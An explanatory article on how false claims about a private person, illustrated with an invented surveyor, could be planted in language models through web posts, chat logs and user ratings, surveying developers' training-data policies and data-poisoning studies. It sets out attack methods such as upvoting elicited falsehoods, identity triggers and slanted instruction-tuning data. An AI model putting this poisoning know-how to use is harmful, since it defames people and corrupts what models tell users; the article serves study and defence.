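# Planting false claims about people in language models through chat logs, user ratings and web text

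## How conversations, ratings and web pages become training data

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on such models, which their developers have trained further to answer questions. When a chatbot answers a question about a person without looking anything up, its answer depends on the model's training data. Much of that data comes from the public, through the web pages, conversations and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that developers later train on. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. It can produce a planted claim, which is a false statement that someone deliberately placed in training data so that a model would repeat it.

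Tamsin Orrel, an invented example, is a surveyor with a small practice and no criminal convictions. Someone with a grudge wants chatbots to tell her clients that she was convicted of fraud. She is probably easier to defame because she is not famous. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that ChatGPT's answers sometimes include personal information about people whose details appear many times on the public internet. Orrel's name appears on perhaps a dozen web pages, so a few false ones would make up a large part of what is written about her.

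### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer gathers text, mostly from the web, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. OpenAI gives the example of a sentence about a woman who, instead of turning left, turned somewhere else. The words "right", "around" and "back" all fit, and training teaches the model how likely each one is. Likewise, if Orrel's name often precedes the word "fraud" in the training text, the model becomes more likely to write "fraud" after her name. The prediction task doesn't check whether the text is true, so any check has to come earlier, when the developer selects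 the text.

Web text enters at this stage. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, collected from about March 2013 to May 2026. It names Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and GPTBot, OpenAI's own crawler. "Community and general-interest sites" are on its list of the most relevant sources. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it may train on public forums, blogs and posts after filtering out spam, hate speech, adult content and sites that aggregate personal information. Meta also uses publicly shared posts from Facebook and Instagram. A forum post accusing Orrel of fraud is therefore the kind of text that developers collect, though a filter may remove it.

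Instruction tuning comes later and uses far less data. The developer trains the model on example requests and answers so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. Conversation logs, the stored records of what users typed and what the model answered, are an obvious source of examples, and developers can edit them before training. Google explains in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) that human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google then uses to improve its models. A reviewer who reads a chat about Orrel's supposed conviction may have no quick way to check whether it happened.

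Preference tuning makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In a common version, the developer collects judgments of which of two answers to the same request is better, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. Paid raters supply many of these judgments and other models supply some. Users contribute theirs through the thumbs buttons and by choosing between two answers shown by a chatbot. A rating carries very little information, so it can favour a sentence such as "Orrel has a conviction for fraud" only after the model has produced it.

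Web text therefore fits most naturally into pretraining, chat logs into instruction tuning and ratings into preference tuning, but developers do not document in detail which data they use at each stage. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data among the material for post-training (the stages after pretraining). It separately lists user data, including interactions with the model, as part of the training dataset, but does not link the user data to any of those post-training categories. Chat logs could go into pretraining as ordinary text, and developers could use a thumbs-up only to select good conversations for instruction tuning.

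A false claim can also reach a model through text generated by older models. OpenAI used text generated by GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to train GPT-6 Astra. If an older model repeats a falsehood about Orrel, a newer model trained on some of that output could in principle learn it without anybody posting it again.

### Which developers train on chats

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford compared what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do with users' conversations. They read 28 documents, including six for OpenAI alone, because the main privacy policies did not give enough information. They concluded that all six developers train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is thinner than for the rest. Its written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in the Nova chatbot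 window that Amazon may retain users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their own comparison table marks Amazon "Not Specified".

Most of those policies date from May 2025, and some have changed since, Anthropic's most of all. Anthropic used to train on a consumer's chats only if the user had opted in or the conversation had been flagged for a policy violation, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) still recorded that rule in July 2025. The new rule took effect on 8 October 2025, after Anthropic postponed it from 28 September. In *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic presents training as the user's choice, saying it uses chats "if you choose to allow us". Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* says chats are used for training unless the user disables the setting, and King and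 colleagues also counted training as a default.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and the equivalent pages from Microsoft and the other developers give the following picture.

| Developer | Do consumer chats go into training? | What the developer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Temporary chats; business and API customers, unless they opt in |
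| Google | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Temporary chats; voice and video recordings, unless the user agrees |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Incognito chats; raw files from connected services such as Google Drive |
| Microsoft | Yes, unless the user opts out | Signed-out users, under-18s, organisational accounts, Microsoft 365 apps, and users in six countries including China and Brazil |
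| Meta | Yes | Private messages between people, according to King and colleagues |
| Amazon | Probably, judging by the Nova notice | Not specified, according to King and colleagues |

Google's setting, then under an earlier name, was on by default for adults when Mireshghallah and Li (2025) compared the main providers in *Position*. They also noted that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had the same default as free users. Microsoft now includes images and files that people upload to its chatbot, Copilot, in its training data, whereas in May 2025 it excluded the contents of uploaded files. Microsoft says it removes names and other identifying details before training. If this covers people other than the user, it could remove Orrel from a log altogether.

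Whether Meta's users can opt out of having their data used for training has depended on where they live. According to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out in November 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would start training on Europeans' public posts and chatbot conversations on 27 May 2025, again with an opt-out. Beyond the six companies in the Stanford study, the Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI trained on user inputs by default.

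All these settings protect the person who is typing, so they don't help Orrel. She can switch off training on her own account but not on the accounts of strangers who type about her, and someone who wants the false claim in the training data will leave the setting on. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, noted that Facebook's revised policy also provides for recording what other people tell Meta's AI about a user.

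When a user rates a response, the developer may be able to train on the conversation as well as the rating. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to that click. If a user sends Google feedback while Keep Activity is off, Google collects the feedback together with the user's last 24 hours of chats and may use all of it to develop its models. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's identity, and may train on it. An attacker can therefore write any sentence in a chat and use a rating to submit it as possible training data.

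The European Union's AI Act has produced some firmer evidence of whether developers with permission to train on chats actually do so. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act's template for summaries of training data requires providers to disclose whether they trained a model on data from user interactions with their products. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered yes for its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. It answered no for conversations with GPT-6 Astra itself, which was not due on the EU market until the day after the summary's date. These answers establish that people's chats reach a current model, but not how many do or at which stage of training.

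Other summaries are patchy. The AI Accountability Lab, which tracks these documents in *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 of them and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The lab graded the GPT-6 Astra summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

### Five ways to get the same false sentence

Suppose a client asks a chatbot about Orrel and reads that she has a fraud conviction. The client can't tell from the sentence where the claim came from. Someone may have planted it, but there are also four ordinary explanations.

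The model may have made up the claim that Orrel committed fraud. A model with little text about a name can still write a fluent biography by choosing likely words, even if nobody has ever written the claims it makes. Google warns that Gemini may give inaccurate information about people. Because models choose among likely words partly at random, made-up details often vary, so a second answer might say that Orrel went bankrupt or had a spotless career. But getting the same claim repeatedly is only weak evidence that someone planted it, since a model can also repeat its own mistakes.

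The chatbot may instead have searched the web while answering. Microsoft says that Copilot searches for relevant pages, then summarises and cites them, and that this third-party content may be wrong. Mireshghallah and Li distinguish such retrieved documents from both user conversations and public training text. The distinction is useful here because a page found by search can supply the accusation even if the model's weights contain nothing about Orrel. Removing the page or turning search off should then stop the chatbot from repeating it. But the same page can also end up in a later training set, and the accusation could then come from the model's weights as well as from search.

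Saved memory produces the most confusing cases. Several chatbots store notes about a user and use them in that user's later conversations. If the client once told the chatbot that Orrel was a convicted fraudster, the chatbot may repeat the claim weeks later, which looks to the client like independent confirmation. The notes don't affect other users' conversations. Microsoft has separate settings for memory and training, so a Copilot user can opt out of training and keep a personalised chatbot. The obvious check is to ask the same question from a new account with no stored notes.

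An honest error in the training data is the hardest to tell from a planted claim. A local newspaper might report the trial of one of Orrel's clients and mix up the two names. If crawlers collect the article, training on it has the same effect on the model as training on a malicious post. Only evidence about who wrote the text, and why, can distinguish the two. Privacy law in some places lets Orrel demand a correction whatever the cause, but the cause determines whether a web page, one user's notes or the model itself needs fixing.

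### What the attacker can do

The attacker here is a member of the public who can type into a chatbot, rate its answers, open accounts and post on the web. A coordinated campaign can do the same things with more people. Neither can edit the training set, decide which logs the developer keeps, change the training procedure or see the model's weights.

That is much less power than a lot of the research assumes. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into data poisoning, where the attacker supplies bad data and the victim does the training, and model poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Orrel's enemy can only attempt data poisoning. Even there, according to the review, many papers assume that the attacker knows how the victim will train.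 In the simplest attacks it describes, the attacker also writes both the input and the answer that the model should learn to give. A chatbot user writes only the request, and the model writes the reply. To get a false answer into a log, the user has to get the model to say it, or hope that the developer trains on the user's words too. Experiments in which researchers put finished examples straight into a training set show what happens after an attacker has overcome these obstacles.

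The developers' exclusions limit a little further which conversations a campaign can use, while posting on the web faces no comparable barrier. Microsoft doesn't train on conversations with signed-out Copilot users, so a campaign there needs accounts, which leave traces. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business and API services, which would be the convenient way to send messages in bulk, unless the customer opts in.

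### Triggers and quantities

A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. In early attacks on language models, the trigger was often a meaningless string such as "cf". Belief manipulation is poisoning that changes the model's answers on a subject for every user, with no trigger. The term applies whether or not models have beliefs. Orrel's enemy wants belief manipulation, because her clients wouldn't know the trigger that makes a backdoored model call her a fraudster.

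Orrel's name acts a bit like a trigger, since the falsehood surfaces only when somebody asks about her. But the attacker doesn't have to insert it into anyone's prompt, because every interested client types it anyway. Fendley and colleagues call this an "identity trigger", in which the attacker leaves the prompt unchanged and the bad behaviour appears on a chosen class of ordinary inputs, such as all those containing a given name. They also observe that most poisoning attacks use an inserted trigger, so much of the published evidence concerns backdoors. That evidence applies only partly to Orrel's case, because a rare string has no earlier associations for the poison to overcome, while a real person usually has at least a few true pages about her.

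The amount of poison has two measures. The poison count is the absolute number of documents or examples that the attacker supplied. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data, in examples or tokens, that came from the attacker:

poisoning rate = amount the attacker supplied ÷ total amount of training data

If someone writes 100 false posts about Orrel, each 500 tokens long, the posts total 50,000 tokens, or five in every billion tokens of a 10-trillion-token pretraining set. In an instruction-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 100 false examples would make up 1 percent. The count is the same in both cases, but the rate is much higher in the second. Larger training sets protect Orrel by dilution if the campaign's success depends on the rate. If it depends on the count, a campaign that one person could carry out today would work just as well against a model trained on ten times the data.

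An attacker knows how many posts they wrote, but outsiders can seldom work out the rate for a commercial model. OpenAI says only that GPT-6 Astra's text data contains more than 10 trillion tokens, and does not say what portion came from users.

Poison from the web enters in pretraining, so it also has to survive all the later tuning before any client asks the model about Orrel. Fendley and colleagues call an attack's ability to do this its persistence. False material in logs and ratings enters later, in smaller datasets and with less training still to come, but it has to pass through whatever selection the developer applies to that data.

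## Teaching a falsehood through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) used a few hundred simulated ratings to get small models to pick a false statement over a true one. Their experiments challenge three reasons they give for why developers have tended to see ratings as low-risk: honest users greatly outnumber any one attacker, past research suggested that preference tuning changes a model's tone and style more than its knowledge, and users can't dictate what the chatbot writes. Getting the models to repeat the falsehood when answering freely, as a chatbot would for one of Orrel's clients, was much harder.

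### How a rating changes a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of training on ratings, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one to the other.

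For a request x with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β × m)

m = log(π(A|x) ÷ π₀(A|x)) − log(π(B|x) ÷ π₀(B|x))

Training tries to reduce the loss, which is a penalty averaged over all the pairs. π(A|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer A after request x. π₀(A|x) is the same probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before DPO began. The logarithms are natural. The margin m measures how far the model has shifted towards A and away from B since then. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β is a positive constant that the developer chooses, and a higher β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

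Each pair pushes the model to make A more likely and B less likely. The strength of the push depends on a weight, σ(−β × m), which shrinks as the model learns the pair and the margin m grows. Suppose an attacker adds a pair to the data in which A includes the claim that Orrel has a fraud conviction and B includes the claim that she has none. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so m is 0 and the weight is 0.5. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to σ(−2), about 0.12, once m reaches 20.

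By then the accusation is about 485 million times more likely, relative to the denial, than it was at first. A modest change per token can produce this increase, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In a 100-token accusation, raising each token's probability by 22% would be enough. Because the weight shrinks, each repetition of the same pair gains the attacker less than the one before.

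DPO needs pairs, and a thumbs-up on a single answer has no partner. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed, learns from single answers marked good or bad. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With the default settings, the KTO loss for an answer y is

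upvoted: 1 − σ(β × (r − z))

downvoted: 1 − σ(β × (z − r))

Here r = log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since this training began. The reference point z estimates how far the model has drifted from its frozen copy across answers in general. The loss on an upvoted answer falls only if r increases by more than that general drift. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and single ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than paired comparisons, so a developer who already has a thumbs button has good reason to use KTO.

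The two methods treat surprising ratings differently. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. KTO's updates shrink when r is very far from z in either direction, so an upvoted answer that the model has moved strongly away from has little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this protects against mislabelled feedback but may also cause KTO to miss some correct but difficult examples. It would do little to protect Orrel, because r is zero for every answer when training begins, however improbable the answer is.

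Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that when raters disagree over the same two answers, DPO can favour the one the minority preferred, if the untuned model was already sufficiently more likely to produce it. KTO's update moves towards the majority's choice as long as gains and losses count equally. This effect of DPO doesn't help an accusation that starts out less likely than the truth. But Orrel may have no honest majority to outvote her enemy, since hardly anyone else asks a chatbot about her and rates the answer.

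### Getting the model to say it

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* can do only what an ordinary user can, so they have to find a prompt that sometimes gets the model to make the false statement, wait until it does, and click thumbs-up.

Hillel and colleagues argue that the model's chance of producing the false statement should be neither very low nor close to 1. If the model produces it once in a million tries, the attacker will probably never get a chance to upvote it. If the model produces it every time, an upvote has almost no effect, because training can't do much to raise a probability already close to 1.

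In a simplified case, the true and false statements differ in a single word, and the model picks the false word with probability p. An upvote pushes the model toward the false word with a strength proportional to 1 − p, but the attacker can cast one only when the model picks that word, which happens in a share p of attempts. The average push per attempt is then proportional to p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The attack aims for a probability of roughly one half.

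GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of its answers, over five trials of 30 answers each. The researchers prompted GPT-5 but did not train it, so this result shows that a strong commercial model will produce false statements for a user to upvote, but not whether the upvotes would change the model. Among the smaller open models, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false statement 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B-beta 68%, though Zephyr sometimes added other text, which an upvote would also reinforce.

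This matters to Orrel only if training on a contrived request also changes the answers to ordinary questions. A model uses the same weights for every request, so a change that makes a sentence more likely after one request tends to make it somewhat more likely after similar ones. Hillel and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of the attack, and the version that also included the ordinary question other users would ask worked better.

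### Choosing between two statements

For the main experiments, the team trained Zephyr-7B-beta with KTO and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Both models have about 7 billion parameters. A standard training set had 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 200 of them (10%), and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of synthetic feedback that stood in for honest users. The attacker's logs were also simulated, and the experiments used no live product.

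The forced-choice test measured which of two statements, one true and one false, the model favoured. In the open-ended test, the model answered the question without seeing the statements, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the falsehood or showed its influence. Human reviewers agreed with every GPT-4o judgment they checked in the final validation. The results with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 were as follows.

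| What the ratings promoted | Source of the rated answers | Forced-choice test | Open-ended test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about an invented animal | Attacker writes them | 97% | 93% |
| Claim about an invented animal | Model, when prompted | 51%, or 65% with the ordinary question included | Mostly the original knowledge |
| False financial news | Model, when prompted | 80.7% | Mostly the original knowledge |
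| Insecure computer code | Model, when prompted | 53% | 60% |
| Claim about an invented animal, using DPO | Model, when prompted | 11%, relative to the untuned model | 5% |

Before training, the model chose the false claim about the animal only 5% of the time, so both 51% and 65% are large increases. But guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the weaker version of the attack seems to have removed the model's preference for the true statement without creating much of a preference for the false one. The test also resembled the attack, since both showed the model a true and a false statement. Part of what the model learned may have been to favour one sentence whenever the two appear together.

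The false news is closer to Orrel's case because it concerned real organisations. It included a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and an emergency rise in interest rates. The model selected the false headlines 80.7% of the time, up from a baseline of 34%. Hillel and colleagues attribute the high baseline to small models' tendency to make things up when a financial question is ambiguous. False news is also easier to plant because it need not contradict anything the model has learned, and the same would be true of an accusation against Orrel. A dozen pages about a surveyor's practice are unlikely to mention that she has no convictions.

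The team then varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, or about 1%, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The team proposes that this is because the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ratings of unrelated answers push in other directions and do little to cancel them. Hillel and colleagues note that researchers have found a similar dependence on the number of poisoned examples in pretraining experiments.

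This is the most worrying result in the paper because one person could submit 100 ratings in an afternoon. However, it comes from a forced-choice test, and 1% is a high share of ratings for one user of a popular chatbot. If a developer trained on a million ratings, 100 malicious ones would make up 0.01%, far below any share tested in the experiment.

The attack also left scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, roughly unchanged. A developer who relied only on usual quality checks like this one before releasing the model would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

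### Answering freely

In the open-ended tests, the models mostly reverted to their original knowledge about the animal and the news. This happened with training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, at poisoning rates of 10%, 30% and 40% (up to 2,000 malicious ratings). In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

Hillel and colleagues take the 16% as a sign that enough malicious ratings would override what a model learned in pretraining. That may be true, but a single preliminary run is weak evidence for it. The run raised the poison count and the poisoning rate together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. It also had the attacker supply half of all the ratings, far more than the lone user described at the start of the paper would be likely to supply.

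The DPO results were also weak. The paper calls them comparable to KTO's, but DPO produced 11% in the forced-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers, far below KTO's 51% and 65% in the forced-choice test. The results suggest that the vulnerability isn't peculiar to KTO, but they don't establish that one user could exploit it to much effect.

Some of the gap between the forced-choice and open-ended results may come from the training settings. The team trained the models for the open-ended tests with a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step, and three passes over the data instead of one, because the models otherwise risked collapsing.

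A more basic reason to expect a gap is that a forced-choice test compares the false statement with only one alternative, while an open-ended answer could contain anything the model might write. If a claim starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing and ratings make it a million times more likely, it will still appear in only one answer in a thousand. The same ratings could easily make the model prefer it to a true sentence that started out equally rare. A defender who measures only which of two answers a model prefers could therefore badly overestimate how often users will see the falsehood.

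Insecure code was the exception in *LLM Hypnosis*, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions. The ratings promoted a way of writing web requests that skips a security check, which the model could already produce. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing behaviour is easier than replacing knowledge with a new claim. An accusation against Orrel would fall somewhere in between, since every model can write "convicted of fraud" but would not normally attach the phrase to her name.

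Whether Orrel's clients see the false claim depends largely on how they phrase their questions. If a client asks the open-ended question "What do you know about Tamsin Orrel?", the evidence suggests that ratings alone would seldom lead the model to mention a conviction. "Does Tamsin Orrel have a fraud conviction?" is closer to a forced choice, because the client has supplied the claim and the model only has to confirm or deny it. Hillel and colleagues didn't test yes-or-no questions about people, and none of their targets was a real private person. No one seems to have published a replication of their attack or a later test of it on named individuals.

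### When the attacker writes the answers

In the first row of the table, the researchers paired the ordinary question with a false answer of their own, and 200 examples were enough to produce the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference tuning can evidently teach a new claim, but an ordinary user lacks the researchers' control over the data and would have trouble getting such a clean pairing of question and answer into it.

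Much of the earlier research assumes that the attacker has already solved this problem. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added their own pairs to two public preference datasets to make a model mention a chosen organisation, product or group positively or negatively. The six targets included Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. One dataset takes its preferences from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit, so votes on a public forum can also serve as ratings. The poisoned pairs made up 1% of the larger dataset and 4.6% of the smaller one, and the attack needed no trigger.

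The researchers used the poisoned data to tune an 11-billion-parameter model on the preferred answers and to train a reward model. They then had the tuned model write 32 answers to each request, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, trained on it, and repeated this three times. They counted the attack as successful if there was a rising trend and at least 10% of answers mentioned the target as intended, and it succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. Positive mentions reached at least 95% of answers for all six targets on one dataset and four of six on the other.

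Negative mentions were harder to produce. None reached that level, and in five cases they stayed at or below 3% of answers. This is mildly reassuring for Orrel, whose enemy wants something negative said about her, though a bad opinion of Pfizer differs from a specific false statement about a surveyor.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also considered an attacker who can poison only the reward model, which is closer to what a user can do with ratings. Such an attack would probably work only if the clean model already mentioned the target in more than about 5.3% of its answers. That threshold comes from one model and one training method, but it fits the argument in *LLM Hypnosis* that ratings have little to reinforce when the model rarely produces the desired statement.

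Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested whether poisoned preferences could make 21 models insert "Tesla", "Trump", "Starbucks" or "Immigration" into their answers. They poisoned 3% of the data by having another model rewrite preferred answers to include the target word, then trained with DPO. The attack was a backdoor, meant to make the word appear only when the request ended with a certain short sentence.

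Averaged over the four names, the increase in mentions ranged from 0.67 percentage points for one model to 81.9 for another. The increase also varied widely by name within a single model. For Llama-2-7b, it was about 96 percentage points for "Trump" but only about 4 for "Tesla". Larger models were not reliably safer, since vulnerability grew with size in the Qwen-2.5 family and fell in the Yi-1.5 family. A test on one model and one name is therefore a poor guide to results for other models or names.

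Fu and colleagues also found that mentions grew exponentially with the poisoning rate. For Llama-3-8b, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplied mentions of Tesla by about four. They varied the rate within a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned examples rose with it. Their result is therefore compatible both with Hillel and colleagues' finding that this number matters most and with the view that the rate does.

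A second attack in *PoisonBench* is closer to malicious rating. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of the pairs, rather than inserting names, so that training rewarded the answer that was worse in some respect. When the trigger was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while truthfulness scores fell by only 2 to 20. A general decline in truthfulness also wouldn't produce the particular lie that Orrel's enemy wants.

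*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) likewise limited the attacker to changing labels on existing answers. Its method, RankPoison, picks the pairs of answers whose labels, if reversed, would most advance the attacker's goal and least damage the model's other behaviour. The goal was to make the model give longer answers, which take more computation to generate. After RankPoison reversed 5% of the labels, the model gave a longer answer than a clean model in 73% of comparisons, versus 57% when the researchers reversed suitable pairs at random.

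Answer length is easy to target because almost every pair contains a longer and a shorter answer, but a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime won't appear in any pair until someone gets the model to write it. RankPoison also requires searching the whole dataset and scoring it with a clean reward model, which a member of the public can't do.

Poison of this kind can survive repeated training on the same data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) applied DPO to a small model that handles images and text, with 8% of the pairs poisoned. The attacker's chosen answers persisted through all five passes over the data, even though the rest of the pairs were clean.

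### How products use ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* assumes that a developer trains directly on what users upvote. At least one production team decided against this. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a deployed chatbot, reports that models trained to predict thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often skipped the button after a useful clarifying question and pressed it when the chatbot was exchanging pleasantries at the end of a conversation. Training on those predictions risked rewarding long-windedness and flattery.

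The team kept the predictions as an additional score for ranking candidate answers. A malicious thumbs-up therefore has to change the prediction model, which then has to score the false answer higher than the chatbot's other candidates. Each step weakens the attacker's influence, even before the developer filters out suspicious ratings. Other developers may use ratings more directly.

Some newer training methods don't use ratings. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a request, an automatic rule scores them, and training reinforces the better ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this leaves no place for an attacker to insert false preferences if the developer controls the training computers. GRPO suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. No simple rule can check whether a surveyor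 has a criminal conviction, so answers about people will probably still depend on somebody's judgment.

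## When the words of a conversation are themselves trained on

Suppose Orrel's enemy tells a chatbot that Orrel has a fraud conviction and asks for help with a letter of complaint. The log stores the accusation, the chatbot's reply and whatever the user typed next, even if nobody clicked a rating button. A developer could use this log as an example answer, as raw text for further pretraining, as a source of implied feedback, or as material for another model to rewrite. How likely the model is to learn the accusation depends largely on whose words it is trained to predict.

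### Example answers and loss masking

In instruction tuning, the developer wants the model to learn how to answer questions, not how to write them. The usual solution is loss masking, which leaves part of a text, usually the user's words, out of what the model has to predict. For one conversation, the loss is

loss = −Σ w(t) × log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

The sum runs over every token in the log. The weight w(t) is 1 for the chatbot's tokens and 0 for the user's. The user's words still influence the model's predictions, because they come before the reply, but the model isn't trained to produce them.

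If the chatbot replied that it couldn't confirm any conviction, training on the log makes the model more likely to give that reply. If the chatbot went along with the accusation, training reinforces the accusation, but perhaps only slightly. Because the user has just mentioned fraud, the model already gives the word a high probability, and, as with upvotes, training pushes only weakly on words that are already probable. At a probability of 0.9, the push is about a tenth as strong as at 0.0001, a more likely figure if nobody had mentioned fraud. The most useful log for an attacker is therefore one in which the chatbot brings up the conviction unprompted, but such logs are also the hardest to get.

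Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested masking in an appendix to *Believe It or Not*, their paper on implanting false facts. They usually trained models on artificial documents, but here they generated conversations in which the assistant's answers supported the false fact. One false fact was that professionals bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In a sample chat, a user developing a course for apprentice chefs asks for recommended reading on baking temperatures, and the assistant insists on 450°F.

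Masking the user's turns weakened the implanted fact. Training on both sides of the conversation worked as well as training on documents.

The assistant stated the falsehood in both conditions, so the experiment didn't test what happens when only the user states it. It's also unclear why the user's turns helped. In the sample chat, the user never mentions 450°F, so the gain may have come partly from training on more text about the subject. But with masking, the model is never trained to write the user's accusation, so an attacker whose log becomes an example answer must usually get the chatbot to say that Orrel has a conviction.

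Developers also have a reason to be selective about which logged answers they train a model to imitate. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on answers from real ChatGPT conversations. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of the logged answers came from older, weaker models, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A developer who trains a model on its own recent answers might do better, but would still want to select the good ones.

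### Raw text for further pretraining

If a developer adds chat logs to pretraining data as ordinary text, the model normally has to predict every token, including the user's. An attacker can then get an accusation into the trained text by typing it, whether or not the chatbot repeats it. The result from Slocum and colleagues for unmasked chats suggests that the conversational format would do little to keep the model from learning the accusation.

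But the model also learns from the reply. If the chatbot wrote that it had no record of any conviction, the log contains both the accusation and a reason to doubt it. The model might also learn that users accuse Orrel of fraud without becoming more likely to accuse Orrel itself when it answers a client. Slocum and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on a claim in users' messages will repeat it in its own replies. The log would also make up a much smaller share of the training data than it would of an instruction-tuning set.

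### Slanted examples about Joe Biden

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) gives some idea of what can happen once an attacker has put finished questions and answers into instruction-tuning data. Yan, Yadav and colleagues tried to make a model speak negatively about Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion. Their attacker labels data for the developer or publishes a dataset that the developer adopts, and so, unlike a chatbot user, writes both sides of the exchange.

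The researchers generated varied requests about Biden, such as one to analyse his health care plan. They then had an OpenAI model answer each request with an added instruction to make the overall sentiment subtly more negative. They removed the instruction and paired each original request with its slanted answer. A model trained on these pairs learns to behave as if the instruction were still there, so the researchers called the instruction a "virtual prompt".

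They mixed the pairs into the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, 520 slanted examples replaced clean ones, a poisoning rate of 1%. The researchers then asked 200 new open-ended questions about each subject and had ChatGPT judge the sentiment of the answers. The table shows the share it judged negative.

| Subject | Clean model | Clean model plus unslanted examples on the subject | Clean model told to be negative | Poisoned model |
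|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 0.5% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 4% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 8.5% | 25.5% | 32% |

Adding ordinary examples about Biden barely changed the clean model's tone, so the slant in the poisoned answers must have caused the shift. The poisoned model was far more negative than a clean model given the instruction openly. It was about as negative as the stronger OpenAI model that wrote the slanted answers, which answered negatively 44% of the time when told to.

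Much smaller amounts also worked. With 52 slanted examples (0.1% of the data), 40% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples (0.05%), 26% were. Raising the share above 1% brought no further increase, probably because some questions, such as whom Biden served under as vice president, are hard to answer critically.

The effect was narrow. Negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%. Yan and colleagues call the attack a backdoor, but its trigger is the subject of the question, as Orrel's name would be.

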